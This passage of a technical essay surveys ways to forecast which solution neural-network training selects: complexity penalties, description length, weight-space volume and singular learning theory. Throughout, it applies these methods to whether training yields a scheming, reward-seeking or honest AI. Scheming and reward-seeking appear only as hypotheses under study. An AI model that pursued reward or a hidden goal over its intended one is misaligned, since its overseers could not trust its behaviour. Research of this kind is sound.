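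### How well the formula fits

To estimate K, Wurgaft and colleagues bundled the Python code for each strategy with any table of data it needed, ran four compressors on the bundle, and kept the smallest result. They calculated the losses by running both strategies on training sequences. They then had only α, β and γ to fit to the transformers' behaviour.

The formula gives a probability of memorizing, which they used to weight the predictions of the two strategies. If the probability is 70%, the network's predictions should be a mixture of 70% the memorizing strategy's and 30% the generalizing strategy's. They compared these mixtures with the network's real predictions on 72 maps. Each map covers one combination of settings, such as network width and sequence length, and includes 11 training runs with different values of D, at many points in training. They fitted the three constants to 80%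 of the conditions and held back the rest. The mean R-squared (the share of variation explained) was 0.97 in linear regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 in Balls and Urns.

The formula uses only three constants per map, while fitting a separate weight for each condition would often take more than 900. But the held-back conditions came from the same maps as the fitted ones, so they mostly test whether the formula can interpolate. Predicting when high-diversity runs would switch was a harder test. The formula implies that the crossover time grows faster than D, and training runs of up to 10 million steps confirmed this. But the last two crossovers missed the predicted curve because the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than the formula implies. The result also depended on lowering the learning rate (the size of the training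 steps) over time. At a constant rate, networks tended to stop short of full memorization.

In three of the classification maps, the two compressed bundles were about the same size when there were few items, but the transformers strongly favoured memorizing. Copying a label from the sequence was evidently harder for them than the size of the Python code suggested. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing code by five, which corrected most of the mismatch. Someone forecasting before training would not have known to do this.

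In this formula, a probability of 50% describes one network whose predictions lie halfway between two strategies, not the share of random seeds that produce each strategy. In a forecast about goals, 50% could mean either that half of the trained networks pursue each goal or that every network pursues a mixture of the two.

Differences in training loss alone could produce a crossover from memorizing to generalizing, so a crossover isn't enough to show a penalty on complexity. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares four idealized strategies and finds that the one with the lowest training loss changes from memorizing to generalizing as the data become more diverse. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) predicts memorization in diffusion models, a common type of image generator, by comparing the training losses of a memorizing and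 a generalizing solution. There, the number of parameters available for memorizing takes the place of the penalty. A complexity penalty is needed to explain why some networks generalize early and memorize later, because memorizing has the lower loss throughout. Liam Carroll and colleagues used singular learning theory to reach a similar trade-off between loss and complexity for the regression task.

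### Wider networks penalize complexity less

Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of the transformers' internal layers, from 32 to 512 units in the main experiments. Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted value of β fell exponentially with width. A small change in β matters a great deal. Suppose one strategy takes 5,000 bits and its rival 10,000:

| β | Difference in penalty, in bits | Prior odds for the simpler strategy |
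|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 2<sup>5,000</sup> to 1 |
| 0.5 | 29 | about 660 million to 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | about 8 to 1 |

If β keeps falling as models get much larger, a schemer will gain less from having a simple goal, which weakens the simplicity argument for scheming. It also weakens any hope that training will select the intended goal because it is simple. As β approaches zero, every solution gets the same weight, which is the assumption behind the strict counting argument. In the example with 99 proxies, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of the intended goal from 91% to about 2%.

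The result on width and Hubinger's view that bigger networks should generalize better can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Hubinger was comparing solutions that fit the training data equally well, whereas in these experiments memorizing fits the data better.

Results from larger models are consistent with the finding on width. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, and found that the larger ones memorize new information faster but are slower to generalize it along a taxonomy. This result does not isolate the effect of β, because a larger γ in the formula would also make memorization happen earlier, and a larger model may learn more from each step.

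### Letting the network supply the code

The size of a Python file reflects how hard a strategy is to program, which may have little to do with how hard it is for a network to learn. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) measure description length using the network itself. They train networks on data in which only one feature predicts the label, and add up the extra loss on new examples until the network has learned the feature. This sum, in bits, is the feature's description length, so a feature that a network learns from a few examples has a short description length.

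Marty and colleagues tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits. Each network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and it could use the digit's shape, its colour, or a watermark at the edge of the image. Colour was easy to learn but an imperfect guide to the label. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. Across all the variations tried, the predicted training-set sizes at which networks switched between features had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes.

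The formula used by Marty and colleagues has no counterpart to α. It adds a solution's description length to its loss per example times the number of examples, so halving the loss gap between two solutions doubles the data needed for a switch instead of quadrupling it. The two formulas need not conflict, since Marty and colleagues count distinct training examples and Wurgaft and colleagues count training steps, but a forecaster has to decide which one applies.

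In a second experiment, the watermark predicted the label better than the shape did, but using it required memorizing many patterns. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermark when they had more. Something similar could happen with goals. If human graders sometimes reward the wrong behaviour, a system that aims at reward gets slightly more of it than one that does what the designers wanted. The reward-seeker then has lower loss, so enough training would select it even if its goal were more complex.

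### Writing a goal in bits

Suppose we want to predict whether training will produce a system whose goal is "maximize reward" or "be honest". The recipe requires the difference in loss, the three constants, and the difference in complexity. We could estimate the difference in loss from how often honest answers receive low scores, and perhaps take the constants from experiments on similar networks.

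The recipe fails at the complexity difference because there is no agreed code for writing the two goals. In English, at eight bits per character, "maximize reward" takes 120 bits and "be honest" takes 72. With β at 1, that would favour honesty by 2<sup>48</sup> to 1. In a program that already has a variable for reward, maximizing it takes one short line, while honesty would need definitions of belief and assertion that could run to many pages, so reward would be favoured by a far larger factor. We have no particular reason to think either language reflects how easily SGD learns a goal.

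This problem also affects simple goals. In Cheese on a Dish, agents misgeneralized less when fewer input channels showed the dish. A Python program for walking to the dish needs only one channel, so it would be about the same length in both versions, and its compressed size would not have predicted the change.

The method of Marty and colleagues doesn't require choosing a programming language. It looks feasible for mazes, where one could train separate agents to reach the cheese and the dish and compare how quickly they learn. Applying it to honesty would require training data in which honest behaviour earns reward and no other goal does equally well, and constructing such data is most of the original problem.

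Language models also learn many concepts from text before anyone trains them to pursue a goal. Marty and colleagues point out that this earlier training makes any solution that draws on what the model has already learned simpler. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a related proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues, which measures the length of a program that has access to all existing information. If a model already represents both honesty and reward, the relevant length is the length of a pointer to the right concept.

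Such pointers can be very short. If they are all the same length, picking out one of 10,000 concepts takes about 13 bits. If the code gives shorter pointers to concepts that the model uses more often, a concept that accounts for 1% of all uses needs about 7 bits, and one that accounts for 0.01% needs about 13. The more frequently used concept would then be favored by 100 to 1 with β at 1, but only by about 2 to 1 with β at 0.5. Carlsmith's rough figure of 50 weights for connecting a concept to a model's motivations also implies that one goal can't be much simpler than another. At this scale, the outcome depends on how readily training connects each concept to the system's choices, which the compressed size of a program doesn't measure.

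## Measuring how much weight space each outcome fills

SGD moves a point through weight space, which has one dimension for each weight, rather than writing a program. Many different points produce the same behaviour, so one can ask how much of weight space a goal fills instead of how many bits it takes to write down. This is the counting argument taken literally, counting settings of the weights.

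Weights vary continuously, so counting networks means measuring a volume. The volume of a set of networks is the probability that a random draw of initial weights lands in it. This definition requires no programming language, but it depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) found that with suitable components, random networks can be biased towards any level of complexity.

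### The volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, volume largely determines which low-loss solution training finds. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, separate a strong form from weaker ones. (Nora Belrose also co-wrote the essay on overfitting.)

In the strong form, training draws a network from the Bayesian posterior, so the chance of ending at particular weights is proportional to their initial probability density times e<sup>−L</sup>, where L is the training loss. Two sets of networks with the same loss would then appear in exact proportion to their volumes. Scherlis and Belrose think the strong form is probably false for real networks.

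The between-basins form is weaker. A basin is a region of weight space around a group of low-loss solutions. In this form, the probability that training ends in a given basin is proportional to the basin's volume, but some points within a basin may be more likely than others.

For any two sets of low-loss networks A and B, the log odds after training split into two terms:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)}+\log\frac{d(A)}{d(B)}$$

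Here μ is volume, and d is the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of the networks in a set. This is the earlier formula for the odds of a schemer, with volumes in place of numbers. If the strong form is true and the losses are equal, the last term is zero. Scherlis and Belrose also propose the looser claim that the volume term is still larger than the last term at the end of training. That would be enough to predict which set training ends in more often, but not how often.

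### Estimating the volume around one network

Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and measure how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes, because drawing random weights until they produced a working language model would take far too long.

1. They take the trained network's weights as an anchor.
2. They set a limit on behavioural difference. They measure the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two networks predict the same probabilities and grows as the predictions separate. The usual limit is an average of 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) over a set of inputs.
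3. They pick a random direction in weight space and search for the distance r at which the network reaches the limit.
4. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of directions and average r<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of weights. Multiplying by a known constant gives the volume. To get a probability, they also weight each point along the way by its density under the initialization distribution.

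The result is called the local volume of the anchor. The power n appears because volume in n dimensions grows as the nth power of the radius. This power makes the average very hard to estimate. In a network with 31 million weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about 10<sup>134,000</sup> times as much to the plain volume, so the average depends almost entirely on the largest value in the sample. The longest directions are also rare, and random sampling tends to miss them, just as random lines drawn from the centre of a needle nearly always exit through its side. The simple estimate is therefore almost certain to be millions of orders of magnitude too small.

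A preconditioner reduces the error by favoring random directions in which the weights can move a long way. The formula then divides by a factor that corrects for this oversampling. For large networks, Scherlis and Belrose build the preconditioner from the running record of squared gradients that Adam, a popular variant of SGD, already keeps. A weight with small gradients can usually move further without affecting the output.

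Preconditioners are easy to compare. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10<sup>m</sup>, so the largest estimate is almost certainly the most accurate. But this comparison does not show how far even the best estimate falls below the true volume, and Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close theirs are.

### What the measurements found

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated chance of drawing a network that behaves like the trained one is about

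$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times10^{8}}}$$

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits for each weight. Local volume is thus another measure of description length, with the architecture and the initialization distribution supplying the code. The smaller the volume, the more bits it takes to pick out the network.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* had introduced this way to produce networks that fit the training data but generalize poorly. The poisoned network had the smaller volume, with or without the preconditioner. It was still smaller when the researchers measured behaviour only on the clean training images, where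 the two networks performed equally well. An experiment on goals needs a similar comparison, since an agent with the intended goal and one with a proxy also perform equally well in training.

However, the poisoned network had the larger volume until about training step 30,000, so someone who stopped earlier would have reached the opposite conclusion. Volume also tended to fall as the image networks and Pythia learned more. Comparisons between goals therefore have to use networks with similar amounts of training.

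Solutions that generalize better can have smaller volumes. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on 60 to 60,000 images of handwritten digits and measured each network's volume by how far its weights could move before its loss on the 60 images rose above a threshold. All the networks fit those 60 images, but the ones trained on 60,000 generalized far better and had much smaller volumes than the ones trained on only 60. The volume hypothesis explains why training on 60 images never finds the solutions that generalize well. Similarly, networks that pursue an intended goal could fit all the training data but fill too little of weight space for training to find them.

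### From one network to a goal

A 1% error in Pythia's exponent changes the estimated volume by 3.6 million orders of magnitude. If someone trained two networks of this size, one honest and one that seeks reward, and knew both exponents to within 1%, the estimated ratio of their volumes could be wrong by up to about 7 million orders of magnitude. Distinguishing odds of 10 to 1 from even odds requires an error of less than one order of magnitude, which means knowing each exponent to better than one part in 360 million.

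Some of the error should cancel when one exponent is subtracted from the other. For example, Pythia's volume varied roughly as the behavioural limit to the power n/2. Raising the limit tenfold therefore adds about 15 million orders of magnitude to its volume, but it should add nearly the same amount for another network of the same size. The underestimate from missing long directions may also partly cancel. How well it cancels depends on the shapes of the two neighbourhoods, and a preconditioner could suit one better than the other. Scherlis and Belrose report the simple estimate alongside the preconditioned one for this reason.

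The method covers only networks that can be reached from the anchor in a straight line without crossing the behavioural limit, so even an exact local volume would leave out networks elsewhere in weight space that pursue the same goal. Some of these are copies, since the 512 units of a hidden layer can be reordered in about 10<sup>1,166</sup> ways without changing the function. Such copies should largely cancel in a comparison between two networks with the same architecture.

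The counting argument for scheming depends on the number of substantially different networks, which does not cancel. Measuring the volume around a schemer that wants paperclips leaves out schemers that want staples. Fan and colleagues ran into this problem in two of their tasks, including modular arithmetic (addition in which the total wraps round, as on a clock). With enough training data, the networks that training found sometimes had smaller volumes than others that fit the same data. They suggest that many small regions may together outweigh one large one, though the differences in volume were no bigger than the variation between random seeds. Their explanation is reasonable, but it could be used to explain away almost any failed prediction unless someone also estimates the number of regions.

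But the number of possible goals may hardly matter on the scale of these exponents. Carlsmith's invented ratio of 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals to each of the others is only 30 orders of magnitude. If a typical schemer's volume were 1,000 orders of magnitude smaller or larger than a typical non-schemer's, that difference would determine which group filled more weight space, regardless of the count.

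### Whether SGD samples in proportion to volume

Volumes can be used to predict what training produces only if the density term is small or known. Theory gives some reason to expect it to be small. Adding a suitable amount of random noise at each step turns gradient descent into a method called Langevin dynamics. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that, if Langevin dynamics runs for long enough, its chance of being in a given minimum is proportional to the posterior probability of the whole basin. SGD is also noisy, because it uses small batches, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate can approximate a posterior if its settings are appropriate. Neither result guarantees that ordinary training will approximate the posterior, and even Langevin dynamics would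 take unrealistically long to reach it in a large network.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network up to a million times on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell odd from even. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10<sup>30</sup> ways. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce each labelling, and compared the two frequencies directly.

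For the most common labellings, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the average test errors were 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. This is close agreement on a scale of 10<sup>30</sup>, but a factor of ten in the odds can raise the chance of the intended goal from 50% to 91%. The random-sampling results also come from an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, rather than from sampling weights directly.

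#### Guess and check

Researchers can randomly sample actual weights when the training set is tiny. In the "guess and check" method, they draw random weights until a network gets every training example right. Chiang, Ni and colleagues found in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that these networks did about as well on test data as networks trained with SGD. They concluded that generalization does not depend much on the optimizer.

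Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match between SGD and guess and check to how Chiang and colleagues had initialized SGD. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' initialization, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check reached 82.8%. That initialization made the weights so large that the loss became very small as soon as the network got all 16 images right, which left almost no gradient to learn from. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check barely changed.

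Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fit the training data perfectly, but further training nearly always improved their test accuracy. Making the networks wider improved SGD's results but had little effect on those of guess and check. So in this setting, something other than volume clearly affects which of the perfectly fitting networks SGD reaches.

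#### Inside a single basin

Scherlis and Belrose show why the strong form fails even in a very simple case. In a valley whose floor curves upwards four times as sharply from north to south as from east to west, the posterior is twice as wide from east to west. Suppose many networks start at random points spread equally in every direction, and each moves downhill without noise. Their north-south spread shrinks exponentially faster than their east-west spread. By the time the east-west spread has shrunk to 5% of its original size, it is about 8,000 times the north-south spread.

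Noise that was equally strong in every direction would eventually restore the right proportions, but SGD's noise is stronger in steep directions. This example doesn't refute the between-basins form of the argument, because it concerns only where a network ends up within one basin. But an experimenter would still have to show that rival goals lie in separate basins.

#### Newer tests

Later experiments gave conflicting results about SGD's advantage over random sampling. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used simulation methods from physics to estimate how much of weight space produces each level of test performance. Across four tasks, the solutions that filled the most space generally performed as well as SGD's or better, and their advantage was greater in narrower networks.

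Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues had used far more. To cover the range between, they studied networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1, so that volume becomes a count of networks. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which moves from one network to another by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy is, and it favors moves toward rarer combinations. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give the relative number of networks with each one.

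For their basic network on handwritten digits, they compared the test accuracy of the most common perfect solutions with that of SGD:

| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |

The gap narrowed in all six combinations of network and dataset as the number of images rose from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600, it narrowed in three combinations and grew by about a point or less in the other three, so it is unclear whether it would ever close.

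It is even less clear that the narrowing carries over to goals. Training on more digits gives the network more information about how to classify the test digits, because both come from the same source. But a million more mazes with the cheese in the corner contain no information about whether the mouse should want the cheese or the corner. On that question, the network stays in the small-data regime, where SGD's own biases mattered most.

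The length of training matters too. In grokking, a network memorizes its training data and only much later begins to generalize. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares memorization to a liquid cooling too fast to crystallize and becoming glass. Gradient-based training can trap a network in a solution that generalizes badly, even though solutions that generalize well fill more of weight space. In such cases, volume would poorly predict what training produces in the time available.

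### A volume test for two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Cheese in the Corner could be adapted to measure how much weight space each goal fills. The network would get a picture of a maze and have to choose the next step on the shortest route, a task simple enough to keep the calculation manageable. When the cheese is in the corner, the right answers are the same whether the goal is to reach the cheese or the corner. The test needs three measurements.

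The local measurement uses two groups of networks with the same architecture. Both train on the same mazes with the cheese in the corner, plus an equal number with the cheese elsewhere. In these extra mazes, the correct answer leads to the cheese for one group and to the corner for the other. Both groups train for the same number of steps. The experimenter keeps only networks that get every maze with the cheese in the corner right, so all of them would earn equal reward if the cheese were always there. The experimenter estimates local volumes for perhaps 20 seeds in each group, with and without the preconditioner. If the average difference between the groups is smaller than the spread within them, the experimenter cannot use this method to make a forecast.

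The behavioural limit has to apply separately to the distinguishing mazes. Scherlis and Belrose average the divergence over all inputs, which can hide a rare but important difference. If a network behaves differently on one input in 10,000, and the divergence there is 10 nats, the average is 0.001 nats, well below the limit of 0.01. The neighbourhood of an honest network could therefore contain a schemer.

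The total measurement needs no anchors. In a network with binary weights, the experimenter would run the Wang-Landau algorithm as Pakman and colleagues did, but replace test accuracy with counts of the distinguishing mazes in which the network heads for the cheese and those in which it heads for the corner. This would estimate the total volume of networks that pursue each goal, including every separate region, and of networks that pursue neither. It would take a lot of computing time. Pakman and colleagues' longest run took 645 hours for a network of about 152,000 weights and covered only a narrow range of test accuracies. Comparing two goals means covering the full range of counts between them, so the network would probably have to be much smaller.

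Finally, the experimenter trains 200 new networks with SGD on the ordinary mazes alone and counts how many pursue each goal. If corner-seekers fill 20 times as much volume as cheese-seekers, about 190 of the 200 should head for the corner. If only 100 do, the forecast has failed, and SGD favours cheese-seekers by a factor of 20 for reasons other than volume. If corner-seekers fill 1,000 orders of magnitude more volume, a single cheese-seeker would refute the forecast. An even split would fit the volume hypothesis only if the two volumes were nearly equal, which the anchor method is far too imprecise to establish.

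Predicting the number of mazes at which cheese-seekers overtake corner-seekers would be a more forgiving test. If the strong form is true, each distinguishing maze added to the training set multiplies the weight of the corner-seekers by e<sup>−Δ</sup>, where Δ is their extra loss on it. If they start ahead by 1,000 orders of magnitude, or about 2,300 nats, and Δ is 5, cheese-seekers should overtake them after about 460 mazes, unless corner-seekers can memorize the exceptions without losing much weight space. A 10% error in the exponent would make a forecast of frequencies useless but move this crossover by only about 46 mazes.

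The experimenter should then change how many input channels show each object, which made a difference in Cheese on a Dish. Volume might predict this effect better than program length, because each extra channel adds weights through which the object can influence a random network's output. The experimenter could estimate the density term with six channels for one object, hold it fixed, and use new volume measurements to forecast the result with one channel. An accurate forecast would justify trying the method on reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions affect its training data, so the data no longer defines one fixed posterior.

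## Singular learning theory as a calculation of which solution wins

The volume around a trained network depends on where the experimenter sets the behavioural limit, and a tiny error in its exponent can outweigh any difference between two goals. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces this volume with the rate at which it shrinks as the limit tightens. This rate is a single number for each solution. Together with the solution's loss, it gives an approximate posterior weight, so one can calculate which of two solutions should win and how much data would reverse the result.

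### Why counting weights fails

In classical statistics, the Bayesian information criterion trades a model's fit against its complexity. For a model with d adjustable parameters and an average loss of L on n samples, minus the logarithm of the posterior weight is roughly

$$nL+\frac{d}{2}\ln n$$

The second term arises because n samples typically determine each parameter to within a distance proportional to 1/√n. Each parameter therefore shrinks the region of good settings by a factor of about √n, which adds a penalty of ½ ln n.

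This formula does not distinguish between two goals that the same network could learn, since d is the same for both. It also assumes that the model is regular, which networks are not. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if every setting of the parameters gives a different function and every small change in the parameters has a first-order effect on the predictions. Any other model is singular.

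A unit might multiply its input by a weight b, pass the result through a curved function such as tanh, and multiply the output by a weight a. If either weight is zero, the unit outputs zero whatever the other weight is. The settings that produce the function "always zero" therefore form two lines, which cross where both weights are zero. Large networks contain many such redundancies, and some solutions have more of them than others.

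### The local learning coefficient

Take a trained network and consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above its own. Call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows a power law:

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. (The volume formula has an extra factor involving the logarithm of ε at some solutions.) Halving ε divides the volume by 2<sup>λ</sup>, so specifying the smaller region takes λ more bits. A solution with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that its weights can vary in many ways with little effect on the loss.

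With only two weights, one can calculate the coefficient by hand. In these examples each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the lowest loss is zero:

| Loss | Area with loss below ε | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | 4ε<sup>1/2</sup> | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | about 8ε<sup>1/4</sup> | 1/4 |

The first area is a circle of radius √ε and the second is a strip. To find the third, we start with the quarter of the square where both weights are positive. The loss there is below ε when w₁ is below a limit of √ε/w₂². If w₂ is below ε<sup>1/4</sup>, every value of w₁ up to 1 qualifies, which gives an area of ε<sup>1/4</sup>. Integrating the limit over the rest of the range of w₂ adds ε<sup>1/4</sup> − √ε. The four quarters together have an area of 8ε<sup>1/4</sup> − 4√ε, and the first term dominates as ε shrinks.

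Counting parameters would give all three examples a complexity of 1. But at ε = 0.0001, the first region fills 0.008% of the square and the third fills 19%.

### The free energy formula

The posterior weight of the region around a solution w* is an integral over that region:

$$Z=\int e^{-nL(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw=e^{-nL(w^*)}\int e^{-n[L(w)-L(w^*)]}\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where φ is the prior, usually the initialization distribution. Inside the second integral, the exponential is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n, and close to zero where it is many times 1/n. So the integral roughly measures the volume at ε = 1/n, which is proportional to n<sup>−λ</sup>. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

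$$F\approx nL(w^*)+\lambda\ln n+\text{constant}$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight. In a regular model, λ equals d/2 and the formula reduces to the classical one. The constant includes the effects of the prior density near the solution and the factor c. When the volume has the extra logarithmic factor, the free energy also has a small term in ln ln n.

The proof concerns a Bayesian learner that sees n independent samples. Using it to forecast ordinary training requires assuming that SGD behaves like such a learner, which the volume experiments left in doubt. It is also unclear what n corresponds to in a training run, as Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who co-wrote the paper on the LLC, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024).

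### Solving for the winner

Suppose one solution has a coefficient of 10 and another has a coefficient of 30, but the second has a loss that is lower by 0.01. The complex solution gains 0.01n from its better fit and pays 20 ln n for its complexity. Ignoring the constants, it takes the lead when

$$0.01\,n=20\ln n$$

which happens at about 19,800 samples.

| Samples | Gain from better fit, in nats | Cost of complexity, in nats | Favoured solution |
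|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | Simple |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Neither |
| 40,000 | 400 | 212 | Complex |

The switch is abrupt. At 19,000 samples the odds are more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution, and at 20,600 they are more than 1,000 to 1 against it. Halving the loss gap moves the switch to about 42,600 samples. That is close to the doubling predicted by Marty and colleagues' formula, but far from the quadrupling predicted by Wurgaft and colleagues' formula when α is 0.5. An experiment that varied the gap could therefore help decide between the two formulas.

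Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this calculation to a simple but misaligned solution and a complex but aligned one. Even if the aligned solution fits the training data better, the posterior puts more weight on the misaligned one until n/ln n exceeds the difference in coefficients divided by the difference in loss. They expect the aligned solution to be the complex one because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, which leaves room for shortcuts that comply most of the time. This is plausible, but they do not measure either coefficient. If the aligned solution had both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, the posterior would put more weight on it at every sample size, ignoring constant terms.

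#### When both solutions fit equally well

The loss terms cancel if two goals fit the training data equally well. The odds in favour of the solution with the lower coefficient are then proportional to

$$n^{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}$$

*Patterning* (2026) accordingly describes the LLC as determining which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss. If the constants are equal, an LLC difference of 1 gives odds of a million to one at a million samples, and a difference of 2 gives odds of a trillion to one.

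More data of the same kind therefore strengthens the preference. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the odds between two solutions with equal loss never change, so an experiment could distinguish the two theories. Suppose two rules fit every training example and their coefficients differ by one half. If the simpler rule wins in 50% of runs with 1,000 examples, singular learning theory predicts that it will win in about 91% of runs with 100,000. The constants are not needed for this prediction because they affect both results equally.

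Predicting the odds from the coefficients alone requires very precise estimates. At a million samples, an error of one sixth in the difference between the coefficients changes the odds tenfold. If both coefficients are around 1,000 and each estimate could be off by 1%, the difference could be off by 20 and the odds by a factor of 10<sup>120</sup>. That error is far smaller than the millions of orders of magnitude involved in a comparison of local volumes, but still much too large for forecasting a frequency.

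The coefficient also depends on the data. To predict whether a classifier will use colour or shape, one has to measure the coefficient for each rule on the training images, where the two rules agree. Adding images on which the rules disagree changes the loss surface and can change the coefficients as well as the losses.

### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a language model by hand. Exact values are known for only a few kinds of network, and theorists are still working on small ones. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for settings that an earlier formula did not cover. That formula had already turned out to be far from some known values.

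Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by disturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. They draw weights from a softened version of the posterior, in which an inverse temperature β reduces the influence of the data. If the volume follows the power law, the average excess loss of these weights is about λ/(nβ). Rearranging gives the estimator:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left[\,\text{average sampled loss}-L(w^*)\,\right]$$

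They set β to 1/ln n. With a million samples, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives a coefficient of about 72.

They draw the weights using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is Langevin dynamics with small batches of data. The sampler starts at the trained weights, and each noisy step includes a pull back towards them. The setting γ controls the strength of the pull.

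#### Settings that distort the estimate

If γ is too small, the sampler can wander off into other solutions. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as a sampled region large enough to capture the volume of the minimum but too small to include its neighbours. If γ is too large, the pull holds the weights in place and hides the shape of the loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, work this out for a loss that rises as a parabola. A direction with curvature μ should add ½ to the coefficient, but it adds only

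$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$$

When γ equals nβμ, for example, the estimator counts only half of the direction's true contribution.

The estimate can even be negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. This happens when the starting point is not a minimum and the sampler finds weights with lower loss, a particular risk when measuring a network partway through training.

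The step size and the length of the run matter too. Scherlis and Belrose object that the sampler may need many passes through the data to converge, and that the pull towards the starting point is ad hoc. For transformers, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a version of the sampler that adapts the step size to each weight.

The estimator has passed one demanding check, on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear functions in between. Lau and colleagues' estimates matched the exact coefficients Miki Aoyagi had derived for these networks, at sizes up to 100 million parameters. But Murfet warned on AXRP that deep linear networks are less degenerate than real ones in some important ways. He said that for language models the absolute values are probably wrong, though changes during training are more trustworthy. This is a problem for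 forecasting odds, which depends on the difference between two absolute values.

Lau and colleagues also estimated the coefficient of an image classifier, ResNet18, under different training settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) led to lower coefficients and better test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The free energy formula doesn't include these settings, so changing the batch size could change which solution wins without changing the formula's prediction.

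### Tests in small networks

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) is the most complete test so far and one of the smallest. It studies an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions. If the weights for each input are drawn as an arrow in a plane, the tips of the arrows form regular polygons in the main solutions. The pentagon represents only five of the six inputs, while the hexagon represents all of them.

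| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon's coefficient is 1.5 higher because representing the sixth input fixes three more parameters, each of which adds ½. From these values alone, the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 445 samples. But the hexagon's larger weights are less probable under the prior, which adds about 2.75 to its free energy. Including this constant moves the predicted switch to 601 samples.

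Chen and colleagues then sampled from the posterior at a range of sample sizes, using ten datasets at each. The hexagon became dominant at a sample size between 600 and 700. Every number in the forecast came from theory, so they had no constant to adjust.

SGD did not follow the same forecast. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 samples, starting some near a four-sided solution and 400 from weights drawn from the posterior at 100 samples. The networks spent long periods near the polygons the theory had identified. When the loss dropped, the estimated coefficient rose, as expected if training moves from simple solutions to complex ones. But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the formula favours the hexagon by about 1,700 to 1 at 1,000 samples.

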